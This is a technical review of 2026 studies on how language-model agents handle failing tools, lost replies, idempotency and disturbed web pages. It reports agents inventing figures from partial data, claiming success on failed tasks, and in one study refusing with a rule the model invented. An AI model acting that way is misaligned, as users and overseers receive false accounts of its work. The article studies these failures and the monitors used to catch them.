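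Longer tasks are more likely to have a call rejected because the layer accepts or rejects each call separately. If it rejects a share $p$ of calls, a task with $n$ calls meets at least one rejection with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 10 percent, that probability is 41 percent for five calls and 88 percent for twenty. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes the same effect in its own tests.

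Yang and colleagues tested this on only one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and in one of their six domains, so the result doesn't show how models differ. The loss is still interesting because repeating a rejected call usually works. Without faults, this model averaged 156 steps per task across the domains. Repeating every rejected call at the 30 percent rate would raise that to about 223, far below the limit of 600, so running out of steps is unlikely to explain the whole loss. The agent may have mistaken a rejected check for a sign that its timetable was wrong. The benchmark also limits how often an agent may query a gap or check the whole timetable, and if rejected calls count towards those limits, some tasks may have become impossible.

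The results in *ToolMisuseBench*, by Sigdel and Baral (2026), are harder to interpret. The benchmark contains 6,800 simulated tasks, such as editing records, finding files and scheduling, and 1,000 of them are for the public test. Each task limits steps, calls and retries. The success rate was zero on tasks with a rate limit or an authorisation fault, and about 50 percent on tasks with a timeout or a change in the tool's expected input format.

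Sigdel and Baral tested three programs that follow fixed rules, not language models, so the zeros are less alarming than they look. The first program uses a simple heuristic, the second also repairs common errors in its calls, and the third adds a small set of policy rules. They made only about three calls per task, so raising the limit from 4 to 32 calls changed nothing. All three completed 25 percent of the tasks.

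A score of zero for every agent may also mean that the tasks were impossible. If waiting never lifts the rate limit and the agent has no other login, no agent can succeed. A simple check is to write a program that knows the fault in advance and takes the best available steps. If even that program fails, the task can test whether an agent stops sensibly, but not whether it can recover. Until someone runs such a check or tests strong models, the zeros don't show that language-model agents can't handle rate limits.

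### Tests with a known way to recover

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into three cases by whether and how an agent can still complete them. In the first, the original tool still works if the agent retries. In the second, one tool is blocked for the whole task, but another can do the same job. In the third, every useful route is blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person. The team uses the third case only in training, because the benchmarks' checkers give no credit for stopping correctly. The scores therefore come from tasks that an agent could still complete.

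The layer also injects random faults into 40 percent of calls to tools that aren't blocked, with visible errors in 26 percent of calls and wrong or incomplete data in 14 percent. It injects at most five random faults per task and at most two in a row on the same tool, so an agent that keeps retrying always gets through by the third try.

The agents were seven open-weight models, from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5. They worked on ten sets of tasks, mostly simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points, and the one rise was within the noise.

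Chen and colleagues call their setting a severe stress test and don't claim that real tools fail this often. They also tried milder settings with the smallest model, on 402 shop tasks. It completed about 64 percent without faults, 53 percent when one call in twenty was faulty, and 22 percent at the default rate. When they varied the maximum number of random faults per task, the model completed 24 percent with a limit of three and 22 percent with a limit of seven, so a few faults caused most of its loss and further ones added little.

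These results also suggest that benchmarks without faults can rank agents in the wrong order. On one set of 473 shop tasks, the seven models scored between 67 and 74 percent without faults and between 25 and 61 percent with them. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from fifth place to first, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from fourth to last. On the telecoms tasks, where scores without faults ranged from 21 to 91 percent, the order stayed the same apart from two models that had been tied. This is to be expected, because a small lead is easier to reverse than a large one. When two agents have similar scores without faults, a buyer shouldn't assume that they will cope equally well with failing tools.

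The five experiments differ more in what they allowed the agents to do than in the errors they injected:

| Study | Agents tested | Could the agent still finish? | Did the harness retry first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 models from three companies | Yes, almost always by repeating the call | Yes, up to three times, according to the pseudocode |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B in three harnesses | Usually not with its tools | No |
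| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Yes, unless it ran out of permitted queries | None stated |
| Sigdel and Baral | Three rule-based programs | Unclear for rate limits and authorisation faults | No, and the agent's retries were limited |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven open-weight models | Yes, in the scored tasks | No |

### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues state in their subtitle that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". They base this on a comparison of the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter models, which both scored a little over 8 out of 10 on completed runs without faults. The estimated difference between the larger and smaller models in the share of their score they kept under faults was −0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Agents overall kept about 40 percent of their score, so the data are compatible with the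 larger model keeping almost nothing of its score or almost twice the share that the smaller one kept.

The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1 percent against 95.6 percent, but this difference could be chance too. Of its 20 unfinished runs, 18 hit the time limit, perhaps partly because the larger model runs slowly on the team's desktop computer. When it finished, its answers scored slightly higher.

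The title is stronger than the result, which the paper's text describes more carefully as no detectable benefit for these two models. The design also left little room for a better model to perform better, because knowing when to retry or switch tools doesn't help when every tool is permanently down. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the experiment can't show whether scale helps with faults that clear.

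The Princeton results are weak evidence for the opposite. Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness generally improves with model size, and the two agents with the lowest fault scores on the dashboard have low accuracy. But their overall measure of robustness also covers reworded instructions and changed data formats. The faults caused the models so little trouble that the fault scores are close to the maximum and barely distinguish good models from very good ones, so this experiment can't settle the question.

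The results from Chen and colleagues are more informative, because recovery was possible but not automatic. The table gives the four Qwen3 models' scores on the 473 shop tasks and on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling (tool use). The share kept is the score with faults divided by the score without them.

| Model | Shop: without → with faults | Share kept | BFCL: without → with faults | Share kept |
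|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9% → 25.2% | 35% | 31.5% → 13.5% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% → 41.9% | 63% | 26.0% → 14.5% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% → 49.1% | 70% | 39.5% → 19.0% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% → 58.8% | 81% | 59.5% → 26.0% | 44% |

On the shop tasks, all four models did about equally well without faults, but the larger ones kept a much greater share of their score when faults were introduced. There is no such trend on BFCL. Chen and colleagues warn against treating their data as a controlled test of scale, and the smallest model differs from the 8-billion-parameter model in more than size because it is a special version trained to reason at length. Still, the shop results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that scale doesn't help. It is more defensible to conclude that larger models sometimes recover better when recovery is possible, although even the largest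 one tested lost a lot of its score.

### Teaching agents to recover

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the smallest model's recovery by adding notes to its instructions. The notes gave estimated recovery rates for each kind of error, a list of substitute tools, and rules such as retrying at least once before trying something else. Separately, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The training began with tasks that needed only a retry and later added blocked tools and dead ends.

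On 402 shop tasks held out from training, the untrained model completed 20.1 percent under faults. Training alone raised this to 26.4 percent, the notes alone to 36.9 percent, and both together to 40.8 percent. Scores without faults stayed at about 64 percent, so the two together recovered only about half of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the notes or the special curriculum made almost no difference.

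The notes take fewer resources than the other remedy, and most of their benefit came from their fixed parts. On the full set of shop tasks, including those used for training, the rules and the list of substitutes raised the score from 23.2 to 33.7 percent, while the estimates of recovery alone raised it to 24.9 percent. In the best version of the notes, which scored 41.6 percent, the estimates were also updated after each task according to whether the benchmark scored the task as a success, information that a deployed agent often lacks. Without these updates, the full notes still reached 37.8 percent.

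The untrained model seems to have given up too early. It averaged 10.3 steps per task under faults, compared with 11.9 without them, and the notes raised the average under faults to 12.8. The agents that Iannillo and colleagues studied sometimes kept trying when nothing could work. Training for persistence alone isn't enough, because more persistence would help the shop agent but only waste time for the car-price agent.

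The trained skill carried over only slightly to other tasks. Without notes written for the new setting, training on shop tasks raised scores by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on BFCL, and the gain on telecoms tasks was within the noise. Because training didn't reward stopping correctly, the experiment can't show that the model learned when to stop.

The advice to retry is also safer in this simulator than in real use. When the layer returns a visible error, it has not carried out the call, so an agent can repeat a cancellation or a payment without doing it twice. A real payment service may take the money and then time out, so a retry could charge the customer again.

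## Experiments in which tools fail silently or complete only part of an action

A visible error shows the agent that something went wrong. If a tool instead returns an old price or half a list without an error, the agent has to detect the problem itself. When a payment times out, the agent can see the timeout but not whether the payment went through.

### Why an error message is the easier case

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared visible and silent failures in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for facts such as the balance of a fictional bank account, forced it to call the right tool, and made every tool reply unusable. With the main prompt, none of the model's answers were misleading when the tool returned the status "error", but 45.3 percent were when it returned "ok" with "[REDACTED]" in place of the balance. In the misleading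 answers, the model either gave a value that the tool's reply didn't support or refused and cited a rule it had invented.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares visible and silent tool faults, both of which an agent can fix by calling the tool again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the simulated tasks when there were no faults, 49 percent when a tool's first reply was an error, and 5.75 percent when the first reply was a wrong result in the right format, such as a negative stock count. A general warning that tools might fail, with advice on recovery, raised that last figure to 27.75 percent, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75 to 43.25 percent. The team gave the warning only in runs with faults, so the results don't show how much needless checking it would cause in ordinary use.

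Silent failures also occur in real tools. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 biological databases and similar resources that agents can reach through a collection called ToolUniverse, and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. For example, an API may return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set. The team chose resources with suspected problems, so the 91 cases don't show how common such failures are. The team also noticed that its agent generally reported outages but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

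### Answers built on incomplete data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* measures how often agents give a false answer after a tool fault. The agents have eight tools, for reading and writing files, listing folders, checking whether a file exists, running commands, querying a database, requesting web pages and doing arithmetic. Three of the nine fault types can clear on a retry: timeouts, network errors and locked databases. The other six persist: refused permission, a missing login, a missing file, a failed command, garbled output and partial results. In each of the 30 tasks, there is another way to get the answer.

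Four agents, running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with faults. They gave the right answer in 45.6 percent of runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1 percent, and asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17.3 percent. Partial results were the most harmful fault, leading to false answers in 38.3 percent of the runs where they occurred. In one of these, the agent received half the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the real total was $48,750. When permission was refused, agents admitted failure in 78.1 percent of runs.

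The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the danger, because the fault had no effect in 84 of the runs meant to have partial results. In some cases, for instance, the tool's reply was a single row that couldn't be shortened.

To test whether the content of the reply was responsible, the team changed only what the tool returned and kept the task and the point of failure the same. Agents gave false answers in 35.2 percent of runs after partial data, 19.8 percent after an empty result and 16.0 percent after an explicit denial. Visible errors prevented false answers in the test by Sethi and colleagues, but an explicit denial didn't do so here. The tasks in this experiment take several steps and offer other routes to an answer, which leaves more room for mistakes after the denial.

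The paper also concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1 percent of the variation in false answers and the model 3.8 percent, so neither predicts false answers well by itself.

Agents rarely questioned partial or garbled results. In 91 percent of the runs with such results, they repeated the affected call at most once. More retries wouldn't have helped much, because the simulator degraded the results every time. An agent could do better by asking the database to calculate the total, since that reply is a single row, but it would first need a reason to distrust the rows it had.

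The team added a monitor with two parts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the agents, reviews the run after an error appears and can send the agent corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether its figures appear in the tools' replies and recalculates sums and averages. An earlier version of this check used a language model to judge whether the answer was invented, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. With the final monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and false ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

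The monitor helped much less with partial results, where false answers fell from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It did not intervene in 224 of those 324 runs, because it activates only after an error. The arithmetic check doesn't help, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch this mistake, a checker needs information beyond those rows, such as how many rows the table should have.

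Prompts have a similar limit. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall but didn't help with partial results. Sethi and colleagues had more success with a sentence requiring the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, which cut misleading answers from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference, since a bank balance of "#Zx!!" is easier to recognize as an error than a sales table with half its data missing.

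### Noticing a fault and knowing how to respond

An agent that gives a wrong answer after a fault may have missed the fault, or noticed it and responded badly. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Each of their 1,106 tasks contains one of five hazards but still has at least one route to the right answer. The averages below cover the 12 models they tested.

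| Hazard | What goes wrong | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name | 42% |
| Invocation error | The agent picks the right tool, but its request loses or changes information on the way | 26% |
| Execution failure | The tool receives a valid request, then times out or crashes | 33% |
| Output drift | The right value comes back in an unexpected format | 58% |
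| Cross-source conflict | Several sources are incomplete or disagree | 32% |

Some of these hazards produce visible errors, but seeing an error didn't guarantee that a model would recover. After the first failed call, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44 to 76 percent of cases, but the models that did so most often were not consistently the most successful.

The team tested five models on 200 of the tasks under four conditions. In the first, the tools had faults and the agent received no help. In the second, the tools worked correctly. In the third, an agent that failed a task received a short hint about the problem with the tool, and in the fourth, it received ten extra rounds but no hint. Hints raised success rates by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while extra rounds raised them by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84 percent with hints and 52 percent with extra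 rounds.

Since the hints recovered roughly 60 to 80 percent of the loss caused by faults, Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. An agent that knows a field has a new name can usually work out what to do. The remaining loss suggests that agents sometimes respond badly even when they know what is wrong.

The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two skills, though. The instructions allowed an agent without hints only one retry per failed tool, so some of the hints' benefit may have come from permission to try again. The hints, which the paper calls "recovery hints", may also have suggested a response as well as naming the fault. Both forms of help arrived only after the benchmark had marked the task as failed, a signal that a deployed agent wouldn't have. The results are good evidence that more time is a poor substitute for information about the fault, but weaker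 evidence about how much of that information must be diagnosis.

### An order whose reply never arrives

Suppose an agent orders one kettle from an online shop. The shop records the order and charges the card, but the network loses the reply, so the agent sees a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the shop, or if the shop were still processing it.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three mistakes an agent can make when it doesn't know whether its payment of an invoice went through. It can pay again and risk paying twice, assume the payment worked and risk leaving the invoice unpaid, or request a refund for a payment that may never have happened.

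An idempotency key makes the retry safe. The agent attaches a label, say "kettle-001", to its first request, and the shop stores the label with the order. When the agent retries with the same label, the shop recognises the repeat and returns the original confirmation. If the first request never arrived, the shop treats the retry as a new order. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's decision against every situation that fits what it has seen. Applied to the kettle, their scheme gives these numbers of orders at the end:

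| Agent's decision | First request never ran | Shop is still processing it | Order exists but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without a key, a careful agent would look at the list of orders before retrying. This works if the shop has finished processing and the list is up to date. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that it can't always work. Suppose the first request never ran. To complete the task, the agent must eventually order again, say within time $T$. Now suppose instead that the shop completes the first request after a delay $\delta$, and that the list takes up to $\lambda$ to show new orders. If

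$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

the agent sees exactly the same things in both cases until it orders again, so it will order again in both, and in the second case the customer gets two kettles.

Li also tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and similar work. The instructions required every action to happen exactly once. After a lost reply, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56 percent of runs (25 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5). When the network delivered a single request twice, the action was duplicated in 74 percent of runs. The agent then sees an ordinary success, so only a key on the first request can prevent the duplicate. The 74 percent rate therefore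 reflects the services' lack of keys more than the agents' judgement.

Being able to check whether an action had gone through sometimes led to more duplicates. Among actions not protected by a key, the strongest models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of those they could look up afterwards, but only 13 percent of those they couldn't. The models that could check relied on a list that didn't yet show the order, whereas those that couldn't usually consulted a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

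Waiting before checking helps if the delay is short and predictable. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes completed the action exactly once in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour did so in only 84 percent. When Li added support for a key to every action that needed it, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

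### What an idempotency key leaves unsolved

Many tools offer no key, or offer one that an agent can't easily discover. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools that follow the MCP standard. The standard's labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they can't indicate a key or a way to check whether an earlier request succeeded. Developers can explain these features elsewhere in a tool's description, so the labels don't show how many tools have them. Agents then have to learn the rules for each tool separately.

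An agent using a key also has to resend the request or ask the shop to learn the outcome. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed 96 stored model responses through different versions of an agent's runtime, the software that carries out its actions, while causing crashes and lost replies. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case to its next stage. After lost or delayed replies, the three simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none.

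The full version combined keys with a record of each intended action and a step called reconciliation, in which the runtime checks the target system to find out what happened. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, the runtime couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. In the kettle example, the shop would have one order on record, but the agent couldn't tell the customer whether to expect it.

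This seems to conflict with Li's proof that resending with the same key until a reply arrives resolves the ambiguity. But Xu's runtime reports the outcome of an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it, so the 100 out of 100 follows largely from that design. Li's solution works if the shop honours the key and returns the original confirmation, and if the agent keeps trying before the key expires. If the agent crashes, other software has to keep the key and resume resending.

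With these protections, Xu's full runtime handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, and when it couldn't save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu tested one runtime against a target built for the study and used no live models, so these figures describe the software's safeguards rather than how well agents reason.

A key for one action also can't protect a task made up of several. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid for a flight on a trip that is no longer happening, even though every call worked.

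A single call can also stop halfway. In one of Li's tests, a database saves the first half of a batch of records and then times out. If the agent resends the whole batch, the first half appears twice. Four models left duplicates in 25 percent of these runs. With keys and a service that resumed where it had stopped, the models left none.

### What a check of the final answer misses

A grader that checks only whether the shop has an order for the kettle will pass an agent that placed two orders. REAL compares all stored changes, so it would catch a second order that was still there, but it might miss one that the agent had cancelled, depending on what the site stores. Li therefore grades from a log of every completed action and counts a double charge even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice for a while.

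An agent can also reach the correct final state by luck. In one version of their test, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a second, invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". Luna retried with it in 11 of 40 decisions. Each of those retries completes the action exactly once if the first request never ran, and duplicates it otherwise. A checker that tested only the first situation would mark all 11 as correct. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions, and two other GPT-5.6 models always did.

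When a task ends in a written answer, an invented result and an honest report of failure both score zero, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates in runs with faults, at 67.6 and 62.9 percent, but Haiku gave false answers in 19.0 percent of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5 percent. Someone who plans to act on the answers without checking them has good reason to care more about the difference in false answers.

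The agent's own report doesn't reliably show whether an action succeeded. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, though in some of those runs they had no way of knowing about the duplication. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that announce when they have finished had claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps. Confident closing messages also influenced language models used as judges, so replacing the checker with such a judge could make the problem worse.

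Agents would catch some of these errors if they checked whether their actions had taken effect. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site and received a forged success response. It reported the task finished without opening the order to see whether its status had changed.

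## Experiments that break or alter web pages

When a website fails, a browsing agent has to work out what happened from the page. The page may show an error message, stay blank, or look normal except for a button that does nothing. Testers can't make Amazon return errors on request, and rewriting every copied site for each new fault would take a lot of work.

### How WAREX breaks a page

WAREX, which Kara and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, avoids both problems by routing all traffic between the browser and the website through a proxy. Because websites encrypt their traffic, the proxy keeps separate encrypted connections to the browser and the site. It decrypts each response, then forwards it unchanged, delays it, edits it or replaces it. The method requires no changes to the agent, the benchmark or the website, so it also works on live sites and on benchmarks whose code is secret.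 An earlier prototype, *WABER*, used the same idea to test two agents on WebArena.

The tester chooses the fault and when it occurs, for example on the first visit to a certain page, on every third visit, or at random. The proxy can also insert deceptive pop-ups, but the main experiments used three ordinary faults. For a network error, the proxy waits 10 seconds and then shows an error page. For a server error, it returns HTTP 500. For the third fault, it delays the page's JavaScript by 10 seconds, so some images or buttons are missing or don't work.

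A different agent attempted each benchmark. SteP, then a leading agent on WebArena, attempted the 660 WebArena tasks outside the map site, which had set-up problems. REAL's demonstration agent attempted all 112 REAL tasks, and WebVoyager's own agent attempted all 643 WebVoyager tasks. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent would succeed. Comparing the agents is still useful because the same model behaved very differently in different harnesses.

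| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, with instruction to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, with instruction to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

The proxy alone didn't lower success rates, though it made runs about 10 percent slower.

### What one instruction changed

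The added instruction told the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error "rather than using Google". WebVoyager's harness sends its agent to Google after an error or a CAPTCHA. This detour often worked when a site returned a server error, and the agent still completed 30 percent of its tasks. Under network errors it completed only 2 percent. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model reported the task as impossible because Google was unreachable too.

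Under network errors, WebVoyager's agent seems more likely to have kept looking for a way around the error until it ran out of steps than to have given up early. It averaged 24.4 steps per task, compared with 17.1 without faults, and the limit was 30. With the instruction to refresh, it averaged 18 steps and did almost as well as it had without faults.

SteP, by contrast, gave up early on WebArena, where network errors cut its average from 12.6 steps to 3.2. The instruction roughly doubled both its steps and its success rate, but its score remained well below normal.

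On REAL, the instruction raised the agent's average under network errors from 6.3 steps to 19.0, about the same as without faults. But the agent completed only four of the 112 tasks, compared with five before the instruction and 19 without faults. The fault may have kept returning after each refresh. The 2025 paper lists several possible settings for how often a fault occurs, but doesn't give the one used for these runs. The agent may also have spent its extra steps on something other than refreshing. Two other models differed in how they responded to the instruction. Under network errors, GPT-OSS-20B reloaded pages 42 times and Qwen2.5-VL twice, while under server errors they did so 107 and 90 times.

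The fall from 42 to 2 percent on WebVoyager is poor evidence that GPT-4o couldn't handle a network error. Most of the drop seems to come from a harness that sent the model to the wrong place and a prompt that didn't mention refreshing. A company could fix both before releasing an agent, or have the harness reload failed pages automatically. The drop on REAL may be harder to fix, but it's difficult to say how much of it the agent caused without knowing whether a refresh would have worked.

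The recovery on WebVoyager is also less certain than the table suggests. The text of the 2025 paper gives the gain from the instruction under server errors as 0.25 percent, but its table shows a rise from 30 to 41 percent. The 0.25 may be a slip, because the text and table agree, apart from rounding, on the equivalent gains for WebArena and REAL and on the size of WebVoyager's drop before the instruction. But the text also concludes that agents with the instruction still did significantly worse than agents tested without faults, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 41 and 42 percent. Repeating the WebVoyager runs would be more useful here than further analysis of the published numbers.

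In the journal version, published in 2026, Kara and colleagues tried training as well as prompting. They used WAREX to produce examples of agents recovering from failures, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on them. Its rate of recovery from errors rose by 88.9 percent in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 9 to 17 percent or from 45 to 85 percent, so the figure shows that training can improve recovery but not that the trained model was reliable.

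### Pages that load only in part

A page with missing scripts, like a tool that fails silently, gives the agent no error message. On REAL's 112 tasks, Kara and colleagues counted 46 reloads by GPT-4o, 37 by Qwen2.5-VL and 15 by GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B can't process screenshots, so it couldn't see when a page looked broken. Qwen2.5-VL sometimes reloaded a page because it noticed that a control repeatedly failed to respond.

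Delaying five responses per task made agents less successful on the copied sites in WebArena and REAL, but made almost no difference on WebVoyager's live sites, where success was 2 percent higher. Kara and colleagues point out that live sites load many scripts, so delaying five of them matters less than it does on a copy with only a few.

However, the agents also controlled their browsers through different software. The WebArena and REAL agents used the Playwright library, and their performance dropped noticeably once delays exceeded five seconds. WebVoyager's agent used the Selenium library, and its performance dropped only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. The main experiment's 10-second delay falls between these thresholds, so WebVoyager's agent might have performed just as well on copied sites. The experiment therefore can't show whether the sites or the software made the difference, and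 neither explanation depends much on how well GPT-4o recognises a broken page.

### Tests on newer models

Recent experiments still find large drops in performance with much better models. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark has 207 tasks, 172 on copied websites and 35 in phone apps, and adds 42 kinds of disturbance, including late rendering, overlays, unexpected responses to clicks and contradictory labels. With the disturbances, every agent lost between 13.8 and 78.6 percent of its score.

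Six of the seven agents used the same model, so much of that range probably comes from their harnesses and from the difference between web and phone tasks. This agrees with the WAREX results. An agent's ability to handle a bad page depends heavily on the software around the model, so a buyer can't infer it from the model's name.

The scoring may also make the losses look smaller than a user would find them. Wu and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as a success if any of the runs succeeded. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the score is

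$$1-(1-p)^3.$$

If disturbances reduce $p$, the chance that a single run succeeds, from 50 to 30 percent, a user who tries once succeeds 40 percent less often. The score, which counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, falls by only 25 percent, from 87.5 to 65.7 percent. The limit of 10 steps per run could instead make disturbances look more harmful, because an agent that handled one correctly could still fail for lack of remaining steps.

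Wu and colleagues also compared the steps agents took with and without disturbances. Even when both runs succeeded, turning one sequence of steps into the other took an average of 0.81 edits per step. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, because an agent rarely does a task the same way twice.

*StressWeb* isolates one simple fault, a click or text entry that has no effect. On ten generated websites with 149 tasks, each such action failed with a probability of 35 percent. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed an average of 54.3 percent of the checkpoints within tasks when nothing was wrong, and 46.1 percent when actions could fail. People passed every checkpoint in both conditions. They took 7.0 steps on average without faults and 10.3 with them. If people simply repeated each failed action, the expected average would be

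$$\frac{7.0}{1-0.35}\approx 10.8,$$

so that is probably what they did. The models had up to 100 steps per task, enough for the same strategy, but first they had to notice that nothing had happened.

### Redesigned layouts and changed controls

An agent may also encounter a page that works properly but looks unusual. In *StressWeb*, changing text sizes and rotating and moving elements lowered the average checkpoint score from 54.3 to 45.8 percent. Adding hidden or decoy elements to the page's code, with little change to its appearance, lowered the score only to 49.8 percent.

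Changing how the controls worked hurt performance far more. When some buttons needed a double click, the average fell to 31.3 percent if the page explained the new rule and to 26.2 percent if it didn't. The agents also overestimated their success more often, and in the worst case claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they had. People needed less than one extra step on average. This suggests that agents rely on assumptions about how websites work and are slow to revise them, even when the page states the rule. The result is weaker evidence about everyday failures, because few websites require a double click.

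The ranking of models also depended on how the sites were changed. On the undisturbed sites, GPT-5.2 scored 55.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.0. With altered layouts, GPT-5.2 led by 49.1 percent to 41.6. With double clicks and an explanation on the page, Opus led by 39.0 percent to 29.0. A single robustness score would hide this reversal, and the better choice depends on what tends to go wrong on the sites where the model will be used.

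*TimeWarp* provides the best controlled evidence on the kind of redesigns that happen over years. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled mostly on different eras of web design. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same, so differences in results between versions come from the interface. Across the versions, Qwen3-VL-8B completed between 20.4 and 27.8 percent of tasks when it read the page's HTML, and between 2.6 and 21.4 percent when it used screenshots with numbered elements. The pages' appearance had changed more than their structure, which probably explains why text was the more reliable input.

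Training on a single design can make an agent worse at using other designs. Before training, the text-only Qwen3-4B completed 18.8 percent of tasks on a modern version of the sites. After training on the oldest version, it completed only 9.7 percent on the modern one. When the same model trained on five versions, it completed 29.7 percent on an unseen sixth, up from 23.0 percent. All the models tested were small and open, and people completed about 97 percent of the tasks, so these scores shouldn't be used to estimate how the strongest current agents would perform. But the risk of training on one design extends beyond these models, because a company that trains its agent on copied websites may be teaching it the layout of those copies.

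### Pages that change before the click

A page can also change between the moment the agent looks at it and the moment it clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. In their example, an advertisement on the Forbes home page loads late and partly covers the area the agent means to click, so the click opens the advertiser's page. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, a term they first used for programs that check a file and then open a different one that has taken its place.

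Suppose the agent chooses action $a$ after seeing the page in state $s_c$, but the page is in state $s_u$ when the harness carries the action out. The error occurs when

$$\text{Bind}(a,s_c)\neq\text{Bind}(a,s_u),$$

where $\text{Bind}(a,s)$ is the button, link or value that the action refers to in state $s$. On a copied site that stays still while the model thinks, the two states are the same and the error can't happen.

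Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine specially built pages and five real ones. Some pages moved or covered the target, some changed a price or stock level, and others had a password or CAPTCHA that expired. Seven agents clicked the wrong thing when the layout changed. All seven clicked at screen coordinates, including one that also read the page's code. The other three (Agent-E, Browser Use and WebVoyager's agent) attach each click to an element in the page, so if the element disappears, the click fails instead of landing on something else.

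All ten agents failed when a value changed or something expired. In one case, the user wanted a plane ticket for at most $600. The agent saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 while it was deciding. The "buy" button hadn't moved, so the agent could click the right button and still exceed the user's limit.

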